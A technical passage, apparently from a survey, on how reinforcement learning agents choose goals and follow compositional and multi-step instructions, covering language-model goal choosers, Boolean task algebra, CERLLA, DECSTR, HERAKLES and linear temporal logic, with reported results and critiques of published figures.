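An agent can't use past progress to choose among goals it has never reached, or to account for how practice on one goal affects others. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* shows that always choosing the goal with the most expected progress is optimal if all goals matter equally, practice on one does not affect performance on another, and practice does not change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions rarely hold for an agent that uses one policy for all its goals.

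The Craftax researchers asked a language model for the missing information before training began. It judged which goals would help with which others, and what the agent should be able to do before it practised each goal directly. The second judgment gives a feasibility score for a goal *m*:

$$f(m) = E_0(m) + \sum_{s \neq m} E(s, m)\, C(s)$$

Here *C*(*s*) is the agent's competence on another goal *s*, and *E*(*s*, *m*) is how strongly that competence suggests the agent is ready for *m*. *E*<sub>0</sub>(*m*) is the weight for goals the agent can learn from scratch, and the weights for a goal add up to 1. Suppose the goal is to have 64 pieces of wood, and the model gives a weight of 0.7 to having 32 pieces and 0.3 to making a wooden pickaxe. If the agent's competence on these is 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The agent can then start to practise the larger goal even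 though it has never reached it.

The researchers first gave the agent a single target to learn and let it practise the other 255 goals as preparation. After about 1.5 billion steps, the average success rates over five runs were as follows:

| Target | Practising only the target | Learning progress | Learning progress with the model's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
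| Have 64 wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

For a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the judgments made learning faster but hardly changed the final result.

Most of the benefit came from knowing which goals help with others. Without that information, no version learned to collect 64 wood or place a furnace. However, the comparison puts plain learning progress at a disadvantage. The researchers gave weight only to the target goal, so progress on other goals did not count and the agent practised them at random.

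When all 256 goals mattered equally, the judgments sped up early learning, but the two methods finished at about the same level. A second kind of agent, which could use behaviour it had learned for other goals, gained more from the judgments, with an average success rate of 31.3% with them and 25.5% without them.

People may solve part of this problem by noticing progress before it affects their results. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people estimate this "latent" progress from what they know about their actions and surroundings. For example, if a potion needs two of four ingredients in the right order, there are 12 possible recipes. Someone who has tried 11 of them without success knows that the last one is correct, but a rule based on past success would measure no progress.

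### Language models as goal choosers

An agent could also leave the choice to a language model, which may have learned from human writing what is worth learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose goals as people do. It compared 175 people with five models, each of which completed the task 50 times.

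The task is a game about brewing six potions, some from two ingredients and some from four. On each turn, the player picks a potion, chooses a sequence of ingredients and learns whether it was correct. After a short practice phase, players choose their own goals for 144 turns. They then take a surprise test on all six recipes. People played on a screen and the models played in text, with their earlier turns included in the prompt.

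Molinaro and colleagues measured how widely each player spread their choices with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of turns spent on potion *i*. Entropy is 0 if a player always picks the same potion and about 1.79 if they pick all six equally often.

| Player | Correct when choosing freely | Correct in the surprise test | Same potion as the turn before | Entropy |
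|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B usually found the recipe for an easy potion and kept brewing it, so they succeeded often but learned only slightly more than a sixth of the recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list, usually without finding its recipe. An agent that chose goals by learning progress would have switched potions in both cases, because competence had stopped changing. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, varied its goals but learned few recipes.

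Gemini 2.5 Pro learned almost every recipe and repeated its goals about as often as people did. But its choices were less varied than people's, and what it learned differed less between runs than between people.

Asking the models to reason step by step made only a limited difference. GPT-5's test score rose from 22% to 32%, but the model concentrated even more on a single potion. Qwen3 32B improved more, from 19% to 38%, and spread its choices more widely. Telling models to act as human participants had little effect. But the wording of the task sometimes mattered. When the task described acrobatic moves instead of potions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate during free choice rose from 7% to 45%.

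These results do not show that language models cannot choose goals well. The game did not reward players for learning more recipes, so brewing a known potion repeatedly was a reasonable way to succeed. The five models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the researchers also tested the more recent GPT-5.4 on the same on-screen game that people had played, and the results did not change their conclusions.

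The study also tested models that chose goals for themselves. In an autotelic system, the model often chooses for a separate agent and can receive that agent's results, as SIMA 2's task proposer does. A builder who uses a model this way should tell it that the aim is to learn many skills, and should shuffle the list of goals so that their order does not affect the choice. A safer design would have the model propose goals and would choose among them by the agent's measured learning progress.

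## Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

An agent cannot practise every combination of the tasks it knows. A hundred tasks form 4,950 pairs joined with "and", and there are far more combinations of three or more tasks. The agent can follow many of them without practice if it treats each instruction as a set of acceptable end states. "And" then means the end states that both sets share (their intersection), "or" means those in either set (their union), and "not" means those outside the set (its complement).

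Suppose a world contains four objects, and an episode ends when the agent picks one up. It then has four possible end states:

| Object picked up | "yellow" | "box" | "yellow and box" | "yellow or box" | "not yellow" | "box and key" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow box | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Yellow key | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Red box | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
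| Red key | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

No object is both a box and a key, so the last set is empty, and the agent can tell before it moves that the instruction is impossible. Four end states form 16 sets, and all of them can be expressed by combining "yellow" and "box" using "and", "or" and "not".

In everyday English, "pick up a box and a key" usually means picking up two objects, but when "and" is treated as set intersection, it means picking up one object that is both. The two meanings agree when the result of each task lasts, as in "grow red cat and grow green tree".

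The agent also has to know how to reach the end states in the combined set. Both methods below require the agent to learn how to reach each end state in advance, so a new combination only changes which end states it accepts.

### Value functions that can be combined

A value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. An agent with an accurate value function picks the action with the highest value.

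Ordinary value functions do not combine well. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) point out in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* that these functions reflect only the nearest goal. If the nearest yellow object is a key and the nearest box is red, neither the function for "yellow" nor the one for "box" contains any information about a yellow box further away.

Their solution is to add the end state *g* as an input. *Q*(*s*, *g*, *a*) is the value of action *a* when the agent is trying to end in *g*, with a large penalty for ending anywhere else. The agent picks the action with the highest value for any end state. The functions for two tasks *A* and *B* then combine as follows:

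$$Q_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B)$$

$$Q_{\text{not } A} = (Q_{\text{all}} + Q_{\text{none}}) - Q_A$$

Here *Q*<sub>all</sub> is the value function for a task in which every end state is wanted, and *Q*<sub>none</sub> is the value function for a task in which no end state is wanted.

To see the rules at work, suppose that each move costs 0.1, that picking up a wanted object earns 2, and that picking up an unwanted one costs 0.1. The table shows the value of the best first move towards each object:

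| Object | Moves away | "yellow" | "box" | "yellow and box" | "yellow or box" | "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow key | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **1.8** | −0.3 |
| Red box | 3 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | **1.7** |
| Red key | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Yellow box | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | **1.4** | 1.4 | −0.7 |

For "yellow and box", the agent walks past three closer objects to reach the yellow box. For "yellow or box", it takes the nearest object that is yellow or a box. No object can satisfy "box and key", so every object gets a negative value. The yellow key has the highest, at −0.3, and the agent would pick it up instead of refusing unless the builder adds a check for instructions that no object satisfies.

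The rules are exact because each value is the cost of the trip plus the final reward. The trip costs the same whichever task the agent is doing, so the minimum and maximum only compare final rewards. This requires three assumptions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and effects of actions.
- Each action has a predictable result.
- Tasks differ only in their rewards for end states.

The full laws of Boolean logic also require that an end state have only two possible rewards, one for wanted and one for unwanted.

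Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent in a world of four rooms on two tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. It could then perform all 16 tasks that can be formed from these two with "and", "or" and "not". In a video game that the agent saw as images, they trained it to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, and could also collect objects that were blue or square but not both.

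### When actions have unpredictable results

The four-room agent still did almost as well as possible when its moves sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. However, *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proved that this cannot hold in general. In some unpredictable worlds, every possible set of wanted end states requires a different best action. For example, an agent whose task is to reach either of two neighbouring objects can walk between them, because a slip to either side still succeeds. If its task is to reach only one of them, it should stay clear of the other. Separate values for each object cannot capture this difference. In a larger world with 16 goals, the combined policies fell further below the best possible score as slips became more common.

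The same paper shows that, when results are predictable, the agent needs only *Q*<sub>all</sub> and *Q*<sub>none</sub>. It can first work out the set of wanted end states, then take the values for those from *Q*<sub>all</sub> and the values for the rest from *Q*<sub>none</sub>. Every value in the example above comes from one of these two functions.

Applying the logical operations to sets also keeps errors from building up. Learned value functions are never exact, and the rule for "not" adds and subtracts three of them. In the world with 16 goals, the set method lost less performance than the original method as slips became more common. This advantage disappeared in the video game, possibly because its tasks needed fewer logical operations.

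### Translating a sentence into logic

These rules work on logical expressions, so an instruction given as a sentence has to be translated first. In *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2021), a small language model, T5, learned to do this. The agent first learned nine value functions in BabyAI, a grid world with keys, balls and boxes in six colours. There was one function for each shape and one for each colour. For "pick up the red ball", T5 then had to produce "pickup_red and pickup_ball".

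The model learned from how often the agent succeeded. For each valid expression the model wrote, the agent made 50 attempts, with a reward of 1 for each success and −2 for each failure. The penalty had to be larger than the reward because the agent could often succeed with only half of the instruction. For example, if the only other object in the room was a blue key, "red" alone was enough to find the red ball.

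The agent learned 18 tasks one at a time, in ten random orders. The second task took 86% fewer training steps than the first, and the last took 98% fewer. When T5 started with random weights instead of weights pretrained on web text, these reductions were 6% and 80%. Both versions used the same value functions, so the difference came from what T5 had learned about language. The names of the value functions may have helped too, since "pickup_red" contains a word from the instruction.

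The 86% figure covers only training the translation model, not learning the value functions beforehand. The experiment tested only "and", although the value functions also support "or" and "not".

### CERLLA

Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to all three operators. Their agent, CERLLA, uses GPT-4 as the translator. The nine value functions have arbitrary labels, from Symbol_0 to Symbol_8, so GPT-4 has to discover which one means "red" from the agent's results:

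1. **Retrieve examples.** CERLLA finds up to ten earlier instructions with similar wording, along with the expressions that worked for them.
2. **Translate.** GPT-4 reads these examples and writes ten candidate expressions for the new instruction.
3. **Test.** The agent tries each candidate in 100 episodes.
4. **Store.** If a candidate succeeds at least 92% of the time, it becomes an example for later instructions. When two expressions work for the same instruction, CERLLA keeps the shorter one.

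The agent had to learn 162 tasks. Each of the 18 colour and shape pairs gives eight tasks, such as "pick up a yellow object that is not a box", and the nine single attributes and their negations give 18 more. The baseline was a single network that learned all the tasks directly from images and sentences.

| Agent | Steps to learn value functions | Steps with instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
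| CERLLA with GPT-4 | 19 million | 0.6 million | 92% |
| Baseline | – | 21 million | about 80% |

An agent that received the correct expressions also reached 92%, so CERLLA's remaining failures came from the value functions and randomness in the environment. With GPT-3.5, a weaker translator, CERLLA did no better than the baseline even after 2 million steps with instructions.

CERLLA used 19.6 million steps in total, only slightly fewer than the baseline's 21 million. It saves more steps afterwards, when it reuses the same value functions for new instructions. In a second test, CERLLA learned from a random half of the tasks and did about as well on the other half, while the baseline did noticeably worse on tasks it had not practised.

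Task reward cannot always distinguish a correct translation from a wrong one. For instance, 17 of the 18 kinds of object satisfy "pick up an object that is not yellow or not a box". The expression "key" would also succeed nearly always, and CERLLA would choose it because it is shorter. The error does little harm for that instruction, but the instruction and this expression could mislead GPT-4 when it uses them as an example of how to translate "or" and "not".

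### DECSTR learns to arrange blocks before it learns words

Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, separated learning skills from learning language. In their Language-Goal-Behavior architecture, the agent turns a sentence into a concrete goal, and the policy pursues that goal instead of receiving the sentence directly.

The DECSTR agent controls a simulated robot arm that moves a red, a green and a blue block. It describes any arrangement of the blocks with nine yes-or-no facts. Three record which pairs of blocks are close together, and six record which block is above which. Of the 512 possible combinations, the arm can physically produce 35.

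In the first phase, DECSTR uses no language. Its goals are arrangements it has already reached, and it rewards itself when all the facts match the goal. It groups arrangements by when it discovered them, and favours groups with high learning progress and low competence. These groups worked as well as ones defined by an expert, and DECSTR learned to produce all 35 arrangements.

In the second phase, a social partner describes what DECSTR has done, using 102 sentences such as "put red above green". Each of the 5,000 examples contains the arrangement before DECSTR acted, the sentence and the arrangement afterwards. A neural network called the goal generator learns from these examples to propose arrangements that fit a sentence. DECSTR does not have to practise any movements again. The first phase took about 72 hours on 24 processors for each run, while training the generator took a few minutes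 on one processor.

The generator produces several arrangements for most sentences, because an instruction like "put red close to green" can be satisfied in many ways. When Akakzia and colleagues repeated an instruction 50 times, DECSTR produced 15.6 different arrangements on average. If an attempt fails, the agent can try a different arrangement.

### Logical combinations in DECSTR

DECSTR samples the generator many times for each sentence to get a set of arrangements. It then takes the intersection of these sets for "and", the union for "or" and the complement for "not". For example, joining "put red above green" and "put blue above red" with "and" leads to a stack of three blocks. The sets for "put red above green" and "put green above red" have no arrangement in common.

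The researchers tested 500 random combinations. Of these, 200 had the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", and many of the 500 contained "not". The table gives average success rates over ten runs:

| Instruction | First attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 89% | 99% |
| Logical combination | 74% | 94% |

The lower first-attempt rate for combinations has at least two possible causes. Many combinations require a stack of three or a pyramid, which are among the hardest arrangements to build. The generator also misses some arrangements. In the researchers' tests, it found between 90% and 95% of those that fitted a sentence. A missed arrangement only removes an option from an "or" instruction, but a "not" instruction wrongly accepts it. Akakzia and colleagues reported only an average over all the combinations, so their results do not show how much each cause contributed.

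A baseline that learned to act directly on the same sentences succeeded on 76% of single instructions. It never learned to stack blocks, and it could not attempt logical combinations because it had no sets to combine. However, the baseline reportedly trained for 14,000 episodes, while DECSTR needed about 1.2 million to reach a 95% success rate on its arrangements. If the 14,000 figure is correct, the baseline might have improved with more training.

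Complements are also harder to compute in larger worlds. GANGSTR, the successor to DECSTR in *Help Me Explore* (2022), uses 30 facts, which have about a billion possible combinations, and it is hard to list the ones that are physically possible. DECSTR takes the complement only within the goals it knows, so in that world its method would leave out every acceptable arrangement the agent had not yet discovered.

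### What each agent learns for itself

DECSTR is much closer to an autotelic agent than CERLLA, but it still depends on its designers for several important parts:

| Part | CERLLA | DECSTR |
|---|---|---|
| Goals to practise | Supplied: 18 kinds of object | Chosen by the agent from arrangements it has reached |
| Features that define goals | Supplied: shapes and colours | Supplied: "close" and "above" |
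| Reward | Supplied by the environment | Computed by the agent from the supplied features |
| Meaning of instructions | Learned from task rewards | Learned from a partner's descriptions |
| Recognising "and", "or" and "not" in a sentence | Done by GPT-4 | Not attempted |
| Rules for combining goals | Supplied | Supplied |

The difference in the fifth row matters when comparing the success rates of CERLLA and DECSTR. CERLLA receives a whole sentence and has to work out its logical structure. In DECSTR's test, the researchers supplied that structure, and the agent interpreted only the simple sentences inside it.

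DECSTR also had help during its first phase. After the agent had spent an initial period on its own, its partner started some episodes with blocks already stacked, and half of them with a block in the gripper. The agent did significantly worse without this help. Sigaud and colleagues class both DECSTR and IMAGINE as autotelic, but describe their language learning as preliminary.

When several end states are acceptable, combined value functions lead the agent to the one with the highest value, which is usually the nearest. DECSTR samples one of them instead, so its first choice may be harder to reach than another.

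Given Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's result, an agent in a predictable world could in principle discover its own end states as DECSTR does, learn *Q*<sub>all</sub> and *Q*<sub>none</sub> for them, and use a language model to turn sentences into sets of those states. None of the agents described here does all of this.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns from labelled recordings to recognise simple properties, such as "red" and "triangle", and learns a value function for each property and its negation. It then estimates the value of a combination with the same minimum and maximum rules, but does not need a complete list of end states. These are ordinary value functions, so the estimates can be wrong. For example, an agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and to a triangle, but may be far from a red triangle.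 Li and colleagues therefore use the estimates only as hints while the agent practises the new task, so it still has to learn each combination.

### Why end states cannot express order

Both methods evaluate an instruction by where the agent ends up, so they cannot handle "first" or "then". *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) contrasts picking up an object that is both blue and a box with picking up a blue object and then a box. The first instruction describes a single end state, but the second requires two steps in order, so the agent's best action depends on whether it has already picked up the blue object.

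"Not" has a similar limitation. *Skill Machines* gives the example of a robot that must reach a button without entering a blue region. A rule that the robot must not end in the blue region would still let it drive through. *Skill Machines* therefore records whether the robot has entered the region and treats that record as part of the end state. For instructions with "then", it adds a small state machine that switches to the next logical combination when the agent completes the current one. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) instead trains a single policy that takes a sequence of logical formulas as input.

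DECSTR carried out an average of 14.9 instructions in a row before it failed, but it received them one at a time, so it never had to keep track of its place in a sequence.

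## Carrying out instructions with several steps

An instruction such as "grasp red cat, then go top left" is harder to carry out than the same two tasks given as separate commands. The agent has to keep track of which step it is on. If the reward arrives only at the end, it gives little information about which earlier actions helped. A mistake at any step can also make the whole attempt fail.

### How errors add up

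If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and success on one step does not affect the others, the chance of completing *k* steps is *p<sup>k</sup>*:

| Success on each step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that succeeds at 95% of single tasks would complete about a third of instructions that combine twenty tasks. To complete 90% of those instructions, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of single tasks.

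The same formula explains why learning is slow when the reward comes only after the last step. An agent early in training that completes each step 5% of the time would complete a four-step instruction about once in 160,000 attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward.

The steps of an instruction often affect one another. An agent that has just chopped wood is already next to a tree, which makes the next piece easier to get. However, an agent that enters a room may be unable to take the next step if the door locks behind it. Comparing the measured success rate with *p<sup>k</sup>*, the rate expected if each of *k* steps succeeded independently with probability *p*, gives a rough idea of whether the steps help or hinder each other.

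### Reading a list and keeping the place

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) gave an early statement of the problem. Its agent moves through a three-dimensional Minecraft world, which it sees as images, and receives a list of instructions such as "visit sheep" and "pick up 3 pig". It gets a reward of 1 for finishing the whole list in order and loses 0.1 at every step, but it gets no signal when it finishes a single instruction. Boxes also appear at random and later disappear. Transforming one in time gives a reward of 0.9, so the agent can increase its total reward by interrupting the list.

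Oh and colleagues' agent has two parts. They first trained a skill network, which carries out one task at a time and signals when the task is finished. They then trained a controller to read the list of instructions and choose tasks for the skill network. The controller keeps a pointer to the current instruction, which it can move forward or back one place or leave where it is. It also learns when to make a new decision, and the skill network continues with the same task between decisions.

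The controller trained on lists of up to four instructions. Oh and colleagues then tested it on lists of 20:

| Agent | 4 instructions | 20 familiar instructions | 20 unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill network | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Decides only when a task ends | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Learns when to decide | 95% | 75% | 56% |

The agent in the second row could not interrupt a task when a box appeared. It learned to look for a box after every task, whether or not there was one, and ran out of time. Another version made a new decision at every step and finished 18% of the unseen lists. It often moved on too early from instructions such as "pick up 3 pig".

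On familiar instructions, the best agent did almost exactly as well as the independence formula predicts. It finished 95% of the lists of four, which corresponds to a 98.7% success rate on each instruction. At that rate, it would finish 77% of the lists of 20, and it finished 75%. Longer lists therefore gave it more chances to fail, but probably did not cause a new kind of failure.

The agent without a skill network had a very different result in a second experiment, set in a flat grid world. It finished 76% of lists of four instructions. At the same success rate per instruction, it would have finished about 25% of lists of 20, but it finished only 0.1%. It had learned to remove every object of the kind an instruction mentioned, even when the instruction asked for only one. This did little harm on short lists, but on long ones the agent removed objects it needed for later instructions.

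The unseen lists contained tasks that the skill network had never practised. To prepare it, Oh and colleagues trained it on analogies between tasks. For example, its internal codes for "visit pig" and "pick up pig" had to differ in the same way as its codes for "visit cat" and "pick up cat". This raised its success on new combinations of an action and an object from 34.8% to 99.5%. The network had also practised repeating tasks only one, three and five times. A similar method, based on arithmetic, raised its success at repeating them two, four, six or seven times from 24.9% to 94.5%. The researchers had to specify which tasks were analogous.

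The skill network succeeded on 99.5% of individual tasks, so the agent would finish about 90% of 20-task lists if nothing else caused failures. It finished 56% of the unseen lists, so most failures probably came from the controller or the time limit.

### HERAKLES turns finished sequences into skills

Oh and colleagues stopped training the skill network before the controller began to learn. LMA3, which chains subgoals proposed by a language model, can add new sequences but only replays them from memory. In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues trained the skill network and controller together, so a goal the agent has learned to reach in several steps can become a single step towards a harder one.

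The agent plays a version of Crafter with 17 goals and without hunger, thirst or monsters. Its upper level is Mistral 7B, a small language model that reads a description of the scene. Its lower level is a network with about two million parameters that sees the game as an image. An attempt works as follows:

1. **Pick a goal.** The agent uses MAGELLAN's estimates of learning progress.
2. **List the subgoals.** A filter selects goals that the small network can probably reach from the current state. Elementary actions, such as "move left", are always available.
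3. **Choose one.** The language model picks a subgoal or an elementary action from the list.
4. **Act.** The small network pursues the subgoal until it succeeds or runs out of time. The agent then returns to step 2, unless it has reached the overall goal or used up its decisions.
5. **Learn.** The language model learns from its sequence of choices. The small network learns from each subgoal attempt, and also from the whole sequence, stored under the overall goal.

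Carta and colleagues use the term "skill compilation" for learning from the whole sequence. As with relabelling, one action can serve as practice for two goals. For example, chopping a tree counts towards "collect wood" and, if the agent then builds a table, also towards "place table".

A wood pickaxe shows how compilation shortens the language model's task. The agent needs two pieces of wood for a table and a third for the pickaxe, which it must make while facing the table. Worked by hand, its decisions might shrink like this:

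| Skills the network has learned | Decisions by the language model |
|---|---|
| Go to tree | Go to tree, chop, chop, chop, move, build table, craft pickaxe |
| Also collect wood, place table and go to table | Place table, collect wood, go to table, craft pickaxe |
| Also make wood pickaxe | Make wood pickaxe |

With fewer decisions, the language model has fewer chances to make a mistake and gets its reward sooner. The small network still has to perform the movements, so the gain depends on how reliably it does this.

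Early in training, the agent's language model mostly chose single moves and "go to tree". It called "go to tree" about ten times per attempt because the network often failed to reach the tree. Later, the language model called "collect wood" directly.

The small network can also forget old skills while it learns new ones, so up to a fifth of each training batch comes from goals other than the current one. In a separate comparison, where scores were lower overall, removing this mixture reduced the agent's score from 15 to 10.

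### Which subgoals the language model may choose

The filter relies on a competence estimator, a language model trained on the results of earlier subgoal attempts. For each goal *g*, it estimates the probability *C*(*o*, *g*) that the small network will succeed, given the current observation *o*. The goal then appears on the list with probability

$$p_g = \begin{cases} \max(C(o,g),\, \varepsilon) & \text{if } g \text{ passes both thresholds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

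The thresholds require that enough of the stored attempts at the goal succeeded and that the network has trained on the goal often enough. The exploration floor ε gives skills with low estimates occasional practice, without which their estimates would stay low.

As printed, the formula for ε gives 0.1 if the network has recently trained on the goal and 0 if it has not. The examples below are illustrative and assume recent training on all three goals:

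| Subgoal | Estimated competence | Passes both thresholds? | Chance of appearing on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.90 | Yes | 90% |
| Place table | 0.03 | Yes | 10% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.01 | No | 0% |

The floor in *HERAKLES* protects only goals that pass both thresholds, according to the appendix, although the main text describes it as protecting every goal. The floor therefore cannot get a completely new skill started. The language model must first reach the goal through other subgoals, which gives the small network a successful sequence to learn from.

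### Results in Crafter

Carta and colleagues compared HERAKLES with three other agents, using five runs of each:

- **POAD** has only the language model, which chooses every elementary action itself.
- **FuN** also has two levels, but the upper one sets subgoals as lists of numbers instead of sentences.
- **BOSS** has a language model that chains skills together but does not itself learn.

The comparison puts BOSS at a disadvantage. BOSS is designed to start with skills learned from demonstrations, but here it had to start with elementary actions.

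After 250,000 steps in the game, HERAKLES had a Crafter score of 39.1, compared with 27.6 for BOSS, 23.6 for POAD and 7.8 for FuN. The score is a geometric mean that rewards some success on every goal more than perfect success on a few:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{17}\sum_{i=1}^{17} \ln(1 + s_i)\right) - 1$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the success rate on goal *i* in percent. An agent that reached each of the 17 goals 47% of the time would score 47, while one that always reached eight of them and never reached the others would score only about 8, even though its average success rate would be the same.

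The other agents learned the easy goals faster and then stopped improving. HERAKLES started more slowly because both of its levels had to learn, but it made more progress on goals that require long sequences. At about 150,000 steps, it began to master the wood pickaxe and to collect stone and place furnaces, both of which require the pickaxe.

However, HERAKLES did worse than POAD on "make wood pickaxe", which all the agents had practised, succeeding 47% of the time compared with POAD's 75%. It also took more computing time, with one training run lasting 200 hours on four H100 processors, compared with 60 hours for POAD. About a third of the 200 hours went on data handling that the researchers had not optimised.

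### From one piece of wood to four

The clearest test of multi-step execution asked the agents to repeat a task. They had practised "collect wood" but had never received an instruction to collect two or four pieces. The last column shows the success rate for four pieces if each were an independent task:

| Agent | One | Two | Four | Predicted for four (*p*<sup>4</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
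| BOSS | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| FuN | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| POAD | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

HERAKLES probably beat the prediction because the chances of collecting each piece of wood are not independent. A tree in Crafter stays in place when the agent takes wood from it, so an agent with one piece can chop the same tree again. The main risk is failing to find a tree, and the agent faces that risk only once.

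The other agents could have benefited in the same way, so their losses need a different explanation, which may be the new wording. FuN and POAD fell below their predictions (0.53 and 0.64) even for two pieces. In both agents, the part that selects elementary actions depends on the new instruction. In HERAKLES, only the language model has to handle the new sentence, and it can keep choosing the familiar subgoal "collect wood". BOSS also chains familiar skills, and it stayed close to the prediction.

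The time limit may also have contributed. The test allowed the upper level 64 decisions. If the same limit applied to POAD, POAD could take only 64 elementary actions, while one decision by HERAKLES could cover dozens.

POAD's result is also less certain than it looks. The reported standard deviation for four pieces is 0.27, but five success rates that average 0.07 cannot vary that much. The figure is close to the variation between single attempts, so it is little help in judging how much the five runs differed.

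Wood was also an unusually easy case. The appendix of *HERAKLES* extends the test to all the goals except those that only involve going somewhere:

| Agent | Original goals | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | 39.1 | 33.2 | 26.6 | 19.2 |
| BOSS | 27.6 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| FuN | 7.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

These are Crafter scores, not success rates, so the independence formula does not apply to them directly. HERAKLES kept the largest share of its score but still lost half of it at four repetitions. Many of these goals use up materials; four tables, for example, require eight pieces of wood, and four furnaces require 16 stones. POAD also did much worse, but its printed scores do not match its printed percentages. Its score falls from 23.6 to 0.396 at two repetitions, which is a fall of 98%, but the table gives 68%.

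### New wordings and a new tool

Carta and colleagues also replaced the verbs in the goals with synonyms, such as "acquire" for "collect". HERAKLES succeeded at "acquire wood" as often as at "collect wood", and its success rate on the pickaxe goal fell from 0.47 to 0.44 when "make" became "create". Over all the goals, its score fell by 16%, compared with 10% for BOSS, 23% for POAD and 26% for FuN. The paper nevertheless describes HERAKLES as the most robust of the four.

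A harder test asked for a wood sword, which no agent had practised. The steps are the same as for the wood pickaxe except for the last one:

| Agent | Make wood pickaxe (practised) | Make wood sword (new) |
|---|---|---|
| HERAKLES | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| BOSS | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| FuN | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| POAD | 0.75 | 0.00 |

POAD performed best on the practised goal but could not adapt its behaviour to a very similar goal. HERAKLES and BOSS could reuse their skills for wood and tables and change only the final action. HERAKLES also had help from its prompt, which lists "craft wood sword" as an elementary action along with its requirements. Its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.37).

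*HERAKLES* leaves two large parts of the problem open. The agent chooses what to practise, but it is given its 17 goals and their reward functions. The tests also included repetition, the simplest kind of compound instruction, but none joined different tasks with "then", "and", "or" or "not". Crafter requires some tasks to come before others, since an agent cannot make a pickaxe without a table, but the game itself enforces that order. With "go to the stone, then go to the tree", the agent could do either task first, so it has to get the order from the instruction.

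### Writing the order into the instruction

Researchers who study ordered instructions often write them in linear temporal logic, or LTL. It adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not":

- **Eventually *a*** (F *a*): *a* is true now or at some later point.
- **Always *a*** (G *a*): *a* is true from now on.
- ***a* until *b*** (*a* U *b*): *b* becomes true at some point, and *a* is true at every step before that.

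Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, give the example of an agent that must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava:

$$\neg\text{lava} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{egg} \wedge (\neg\text{lava} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{pickaxe} \wedge (\neg\text{lava} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{door}))))$$

The image of the world shows where the agent is, but not where it has been. A program can keep track by rewriting the formula after every step, so that it contains only what the agent still has to do:

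| Event | What remains |
|---|---|
| Start | Egg, then pickaxe, then door, avoiding lava |
| The agent steps on the pickaxe | No change, because the egg comes first |
| It reaches the egg | Pickaxe, then door, avoiding lava |
| It returns to the pickaxe | Door, avoiding lava |
| It reaches the door | Nothing: reward of 1 |
| It touches lava before the door | The task has become impossible: reward of −1 |

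The formula therefore also provides a reward function, as long as the agent can recognise an egg, a door and lava.

In this notation, a formula for "grasp blue chair twice" has to require the agent to hold the chair, then not hold it, then hold it again. The formula "eventually hold the chair, and eventually hold the chair" is true after the agent has picked it up once, because one moment can satisfy both parts.

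### One step at a time, or looking ahead

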